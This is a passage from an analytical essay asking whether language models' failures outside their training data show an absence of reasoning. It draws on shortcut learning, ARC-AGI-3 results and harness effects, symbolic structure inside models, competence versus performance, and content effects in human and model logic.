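The models' narrow training is harder to dismiss. Those trained from scratch saw only a few operations, so their training did little to teach them that instructions can combine freely. Lake and Baroni's transformer became far better at new combinations after training on tasks in which word meanings changed, and large language models have been trained on many kinds of instruction. Fine-tuning a large model on a few sequences may also make it rely on a narrow pattern, just as adding HANS examples to BERT's training made it reject passive sentences.

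The models failed on sequences missing from their training data, but they quickly learned to handle one when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples used it.

### Rewards that favour shortcuts

The models in that study learned by imitating worked examples. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a theory of reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. They argue that gradient descent favours a simple shortcut over a more complex correct method whenever the training problems allow both. In their analysis, the risk depends on how well the problems cover different meanings, not on how many there are, so adding more problems of the same kind may not help, as with the images of stars and moons.

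As a remedy, they propose rewarding the steps as well, using a *process reward model* that judges each one. With the letter strings, this could help when a model asked to shift and then rotate APPLE rotates first, writing NCCYR, and still reaches CCYRN. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce this, whereas rewarding each step would not. According to the theory, step rewards can rule out such shortcuts, but in practice this requires a judge that recognises wrong steps. The judge also can't detect a shortcut that doesn't appear in the written steps.

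In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) propose measuring reasoning by whether a model can handle problems that need more complex solutions than any in its training data. Complexity differs from length, since a short logic puzzle may need many steps while a long row of identical letters may be easy to process. The proposed test also differs from combining a fixed number of familiar parts, because the complexity of the solutions has no upper limit. They argue that more data can't fully solve the problem, since a harder example always exists, and that a model also needs a suitable inductive bias.

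A solution's complexity can be measured by the number of steps it needs or by the length of the program that produces it. In the Tower of Hanoi, going from 5 disks to 15 multiplies the number of moves by about 1,000 but hardly changes the program. This difference explains much of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, because one side tested whether models could carry out the moves and the other tested whether they could write the program.

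The proposal is hard to apply to commercial models, since it requires knowing the most complex solution in their training data. It also doesn't predict how far beyond that level of complexity a particular model will succeed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how a model copes with a task whose rules it has to discover. Altered school problems and familiar puzzles can't show this. A player receives no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how much a player completes and how few actions it needs.

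At first, leading models scored almost nothing. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* described the foundation's analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The models often identified what a single action did but not how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

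A model could also be misled by succeeding with a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game on the theory that a click teleports its character, when the game required pushing and matching shapes. The level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work, but the model kept a version of it on the next level and got stuck. The theory was like a shortcut in a trained network, except that the model had formed it during a single game.

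These results were soon out of date. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, or *harness*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 7.8% in the same harness.

A harness determines what a model can carry over from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps any notes the model chooses to write but, The Decoder reported, discards its reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. Astra scored 99.9% with similar features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although the two came from different harnesses.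 The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% on the same harness, which is still a very large gain.

Low scores are harder to interpret because the harness affects them. At its "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other. The lower score mostly reflects the lack of a good way to keep track of what the model had learned, rather than an inability to learn the games.

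Astra also learned quickly. With the more generous harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. As it played, Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its plans, in a compact code that it made up along the way. These notes are close to the world model that researchers had looked for in the orbit network, though they don't show how Astra represents the game internally.

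The scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But other games in the series have been public since March, and a developer could train a model on those or on similar ones. The result is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a new game, but weaker evidence that this kind of game was unfamiliar to it. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

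### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Contamination is less of a concern when nobody knows the answer. A proof of an open mathematical problem can't have been in the training text, although useful methods and partial results may have been. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how the model was trained.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. He contrasts this and earlier gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with the collapse of reasoning models on simple puzzles. He considers the science of what these models do far from settled.

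OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that a network of points joined by lines always has a collection of closed loops that together use each line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. For example, the loops around the six faces of a cube use each edge twice, but a proof has to cover every such network. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems and had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

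The claims about Sol and Astra come from OpenAI, which built the models. Its announcement cannot replace confirmation of the proof by independent mathematicians or by a program that checks every logical step. Even if the proof were confirmed, we would still not know how often the model fails on similar problems, since companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures. But a correct proof of an open problem would show that a model can produce a long, valid argument that nobody had written before, which readers might have doubted after the failures on the Tower of Hanoi.

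## Whether failure outside the training data shows an absence of reasoning

Critics of neural networks often take failures such as those on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence that the systems do not reason at all. In full, the argument runs:

1. Training only fits outputs to inputs.
2. Fitting rewards any correlation that works on the training data.
3. A system that relies on such correlations fails when they break.
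4. Reasoning means applying rules that hold whether or not a case is familiar.
5. So these systems do not reason.

Pearl's version rests mainly on the claim about training. He told an interviewer in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting" because they stay at the level of association. He has since made an exception for language models. In a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, he said his earlier argument had not accounted for training text that already contains causal information, which a model can repeat without seeing the underlying data.

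In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses a network trained to copy even binary numbers. It copies 1010 correctly, but outputs 1110 when given the odd number 1111. The last digit was 0 in every training example, so gradient descent only ever pushed that output towards 0. People who see the same examples usually guess that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations on variables, such as "output x, whatever x is", and he has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. He doesn't dismiss every success of current models. Quanta Magazine quotes him and the computer scientist Ernest Davis as saying that even very successful mathematicians might list an Olympiad gold medal on their CVs for life.

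### What a training objective leaves open

The first two premises are roughly true of supervised training, because gradient descent lowers the loss regardless of why an output is right. But they describe the training objective, which very different mechanisms can satisfy. The network that added by rotating around circles had first memorised the same sums under the same objective. Finding out which mechanism a network has learned requires looking inside it.

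McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for symbols in language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Two of the four researchers, McCoy and Linzen, had also worked on HANS. The paper begins with the problem of word order. If a model represented each word as a list of numbers and added the lists together, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total. A *tensor product representation* avoids this by multiplying each word's list by a second list representing the word's role.

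Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in its role's list gives a small table, and adding the tables for both words gives

cats as subject, dogs as object: first row 1, 3; second row 2, 1

dogs as subject, cats as object: first row 3, 1; second row 1, 2.

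Simply adding the two words would give (4, 3) both times.

The researchers fitted a formula of this kind to a network's internal activity, replaced the activity with the formula's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answer. Their most thorough test used GPT-OSS-20b, a language model whose parameters OpenAI has published, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. Replacing the model's representations of the problems lowered its accuracy by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

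The researchers also edited single parts of a representation. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. Subtracting the pattern for "3 in this position" from the model's activity and adding the pattern for "8 in this position" should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. This is good evidence that the model uses the structure, because changing one part changed the answer as predicted.

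McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model is approximately symbolic, since a true symbol system would have followed every edit. In another test, they trained a second network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activity at the final full stop. The second network was right 71% of the time with the real activity and 96% with the formula's version, which suggests that the model's own symbols are a noisy version of the ideal ones. The result counts against the view that neural networks make symbols unnecessary, but it doesn't fully support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must implement a symbol system.

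The researchers suggest that networks with such structure may still do badly on new combinations because they build orderly representations only for combinations they have met. In some older word models, the list of numbers for "king", minus the list for "man", plus the list for "woman", came out close to the list for "queen". But those models stored a separate list for each word, so if "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its list to the right place.

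The study covered only roles that the researchers chose in advance, for problems with simple and regular formats. They also studied how the model stores a problem, but not how it gets from there to an answer. A model could correctly represent who did what to whom and still draw a bad inference from it.

Nothing in the training objective guarantees such structure, and a supporter of the original argument can accept these findings and still point this out. For causal questions, Pearl's side can also cite a theorem about what passive data can't determine. But the lack of a guarantee shows only that training may fail to produce a system that reasons. The original argument depends on the stronger claim that training has failed to do so in existing systems.

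### Competence and performance

Systems that rely on a correlation tend to fail when that correlation no longer holds. But the argument depends on the converse, that a system that fails must have relied on a correlation, and this does not follow because a failure can have other causes.

A network can fail outside its training data because the data don't show which of several rules is intended. The even numbers in Marcus's example fit both "copy the number" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0", so a network could learn either rule from them. People choose copying, so they have something the network lacks, as Marcus can point out, but it may be an inductive bias or experience with copying, and lacking either is different from being unable to reason.

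Another cause of failure is the test itself. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Most English speakers know the grammar of a sentence like "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", but they get lost because they can't keep track of so many unfinished clauses. Similarly, babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

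Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with a case in which an apparent difference shrank.

Researchers can give a network a human limitation before comparing it with people. A network receives an image's exact pixels, while a person sees the image through an eye with limited sharpness. This difference in input, rather than a deep difference in how the two process images, may explain why people usually can't see the changes that make an adversarial image fool a network. When researchers added a model of the retina to networks and looked for changes that would fool them, the changes gave a picture of a cat visibly dog-like features. People who saw the picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

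A standard image classifier has to choose one of its labels even for a meaningless pattern. Firestone and a colleague showed people such patterns and made them choose from a few of these labels too. The participants picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. A network that labels an abstract pattern "guitar" may therefore only be choosing the least bad option, although this doesn't explain its high certainty.

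The tasks given to people and networks can also differ. In one study, both had to recognise objects in smaller and smaller cut-outs of images. People's accuracy dropped suddenly at a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the cut-outs by testing people. When another group chose them by testing a network, the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly.

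If researchers can always blame the test for a failure, no result will count as evidence of missing competence. Firestone's answer is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. For example, chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the linguistic ability itself.

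Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks easily learned to tell whether two objects touched, but all performed at or near chance when judging whether the two were the same. People find this judgement trivial, and they chose between the same two answers as the networks, so neither human limitations nor different answer options can explain the gap. It is fair to conclude that these nine networks lacked a rule for sameness, but not that every neural network must lack one.

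The results on language models are similarly mixed. GPT-6 Astra's low score in one ARC-AGI-3 set-up was mostly due to the set-up, but output limits don't explain the early illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues asked models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When the puzzles were written as text, models often reached the right answer with a rule based on a superficial shortcut. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but models still stated many of the intended rules and then failed to apply them. Accuracy alone would therefore overrate the models' abstract reasoning on text and underrate it on pictures.

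The distinction is harder to draw for a neural network than for a person. A speaker's memory limit is plausibly separate from their knowledge of grammar, because pen and paper can ease the limit. In a transformer, the same parameters store what the network has learned and carry out the steps, so it isn't always clear what it would mean to remove an obstacle.

### How familiar content affects people and models

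The premise that reasoning works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases describes formal logic, in which the form of an argument alone decides whether it is valid. People fall well short of that. Consider this argument:

All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

The argument is invalid, because it might be that none of the professors who read are students. Most people find this fault harder to see when "write essays" replaces "are professors", because the conclusion becomes believable. In an older experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

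In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models have the same weakness. They gave people and five models three kinds of problem, all newly written so that the models could not have memorised them.

The Wason selection task was the hardest. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that must be turned over to check the rule "if a card has a D, it has a 3 on the other side". The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but most people pick D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

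| Task | Advantage of believable or realistic content in people | In the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a comparison, such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" | Not significant | Not significant in any |
| Judging whether a syllogism is valid | Significant | Significant in all five |
| Wason task, realistic against arbitrary rules | Significant | Significant in three, marginal in two |

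Accuracy on the comparisons was high for everyone, which left little room for an effect.

People scored very low on the Wason task. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, includes a statistical model of their answers. For a typical rule in the first round of testing, the estimated log-odds of a correct choice are −2.772 with arbitrary content and −2.772 + 1.055 = −1.717 with realistic content, or about 6% and 15% correct. Picking two of the four cards at random would succeed 17% of the time. People did worse than that on arbitrary rules because many consistently chose the two cards that the rule mentions.

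The models generally did better than the people. Under one scoring method, the larger version of Google's PaLM 2 got over 75% right on every kind of rule. The models also made different errors, choosing the two mentioned cards less often than people did and cards like the F more often. Similar effects of content therefore don't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way. These models are now old, although Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects of content in several Gemini models that were new in 2024. Asking a strong model to write out its steps first could considerably raise its accuracy on arbitrary rules.

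They conclude that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that this bias threatens comparisons with deep networks, because researchers have examined the machines' performance sceptically but rarely the human performance they compare it with.

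Marcus, who supports the argument, wrote about *The Illusion of Thinking* in 2025 and granted that many people would also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He replied that people invented computers precisely because people are unreliable at such work, so an advanced AI should meet a higher standard. That standard is sensible, but it concerns how reliable a system should be, and people who fall short of it still reason.

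A second answer is that people can overcome the effect of content with effort. The evidence is mixed. In the Wason task, the slowest 15% of participants did better than chance on realistic rules but stayed close to chance on arbitrary ones. In earlier research, mathematics students and academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary problems right.

The third answer is that a model may show content effects only because it copies the mistakes in human writing. Lampinen and colleagues accept that this is possible, but also suggest that people and models might both develop the bias because believable conclusions are usually true, which makes belief a useful guide. Their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

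If reasoning requires rules that work regardless of content, then most people don't reason on the Wason selection task. If it only requires rules that work fairly often on unfamiliar content, then a list of failures can't show that a system lacks reasoning, because that also depends on how often the system succeeds.

### A calculator, a person and a table of replies

A pocket calculator correctly multiplies numbers that nobody has entered before, within the limits of its display, yet few people would say that it reasons. Success on unfamiliar cases is therefore not sufficient for reasoning. A reasoner might also need to find the rule for itself or know when to use it, but testing one skill on new inputs doesn't measure either ability.

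A person who knows long multiplication might still get 1% of the single-digit multiplications wrong. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four of these steps, and the person would get all of them right 96% of the time (0.99⁴). Two eight-digit numbers take 64 steps, and the figure drops to 53% (0.99⁶⁴), before counting mistakes in the additions. The person's accuracy falls on longer problems although they understand the method just as well. Reliable success outside familiar cases is therefore not necessary for reasoning either.

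The pattern of errors can help distinguish someone who knows a method but makes slips from someone who never understood it. Random slips should be about equally common at every step and disappear when the person checks the work. The reasoning models' errors in the Tower of Hanoi did not fit a constant rate of slips, which is evidence against this explanation. But a person who lost track during a long calculation would also make more mistakes as it went on, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models lacked the method.

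The third case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could hold a conversation as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

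Such a machine could never exist. If a person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly, and one conceivable exception is enough to refute that definition.

The size of the table matters much more when good behaviour is used as evidence about a real system. The sliding-puzzle network, for example, had seen far too few boards to look up its solutions. Block's machine also never generalises, because its table already contains every conversation within the length limit and has no entries for longer ones. Testing a system on new inputs is a good way to rule out a lookup table, but the calculator shows that passing such tests doesn't establish reasoning.

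### Process, behaviour and learning

Whether the three cases show an absence of reasoning depends on how reasoning is defined. Quanta Magazine gives a typical definition based on process, in which reasoning reaches a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A definition based on behaviour requires only sensible answers. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Although his definition is of intelligence, people often use his tests in arguments about reasoning too.

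| Definition | Calculator | Person who makes slips | Block's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies a rule to any case | Yes, in arithmetic | Not reliably | No |
| Links steps that follow logically | Arguably, in arithmetic | Mostly | No |
| Gives sensible answers | Only in arithmetic | Mostly | Yes |
| Acquires new skills efficiently | No | Yes | No |

A definition by process excludes Block's machine, as most people would want, but it is hard to apply to language models. A chain of thought looks like a series of logical steps, but it is imperfect evidence of what produced the answer, because the small models trained on letter strings sometimes wrote the wrong steps and still reached the right answer. Studies like the one by McCoy and colleagues examine the process more directly, but so far only on simple problems.

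A behavioural definition of reasoning is much easier to test, and it may be enough for someone who only wants correct answers. But it gives no reason to expect the answers to stay correct when the questions change, which is what the critics worry about.

Chollet's definition handles all three cases well. Under it, we can conclude little from a high score without knowing how much experience the system needed to reach it. Lake and Baroni's meta-trained network learned a new miniature language from a few examples, but only after practising on many others. Chollet would count that practice as experience, just as he would count a person's years of speaking English. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not, but denied that it was artificial general intelligence.

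On this view, it matters how many examples a system needs to recover from a failure. The SCAN network learned to use "jump" in longer commands, but it needed more examples than most people would.
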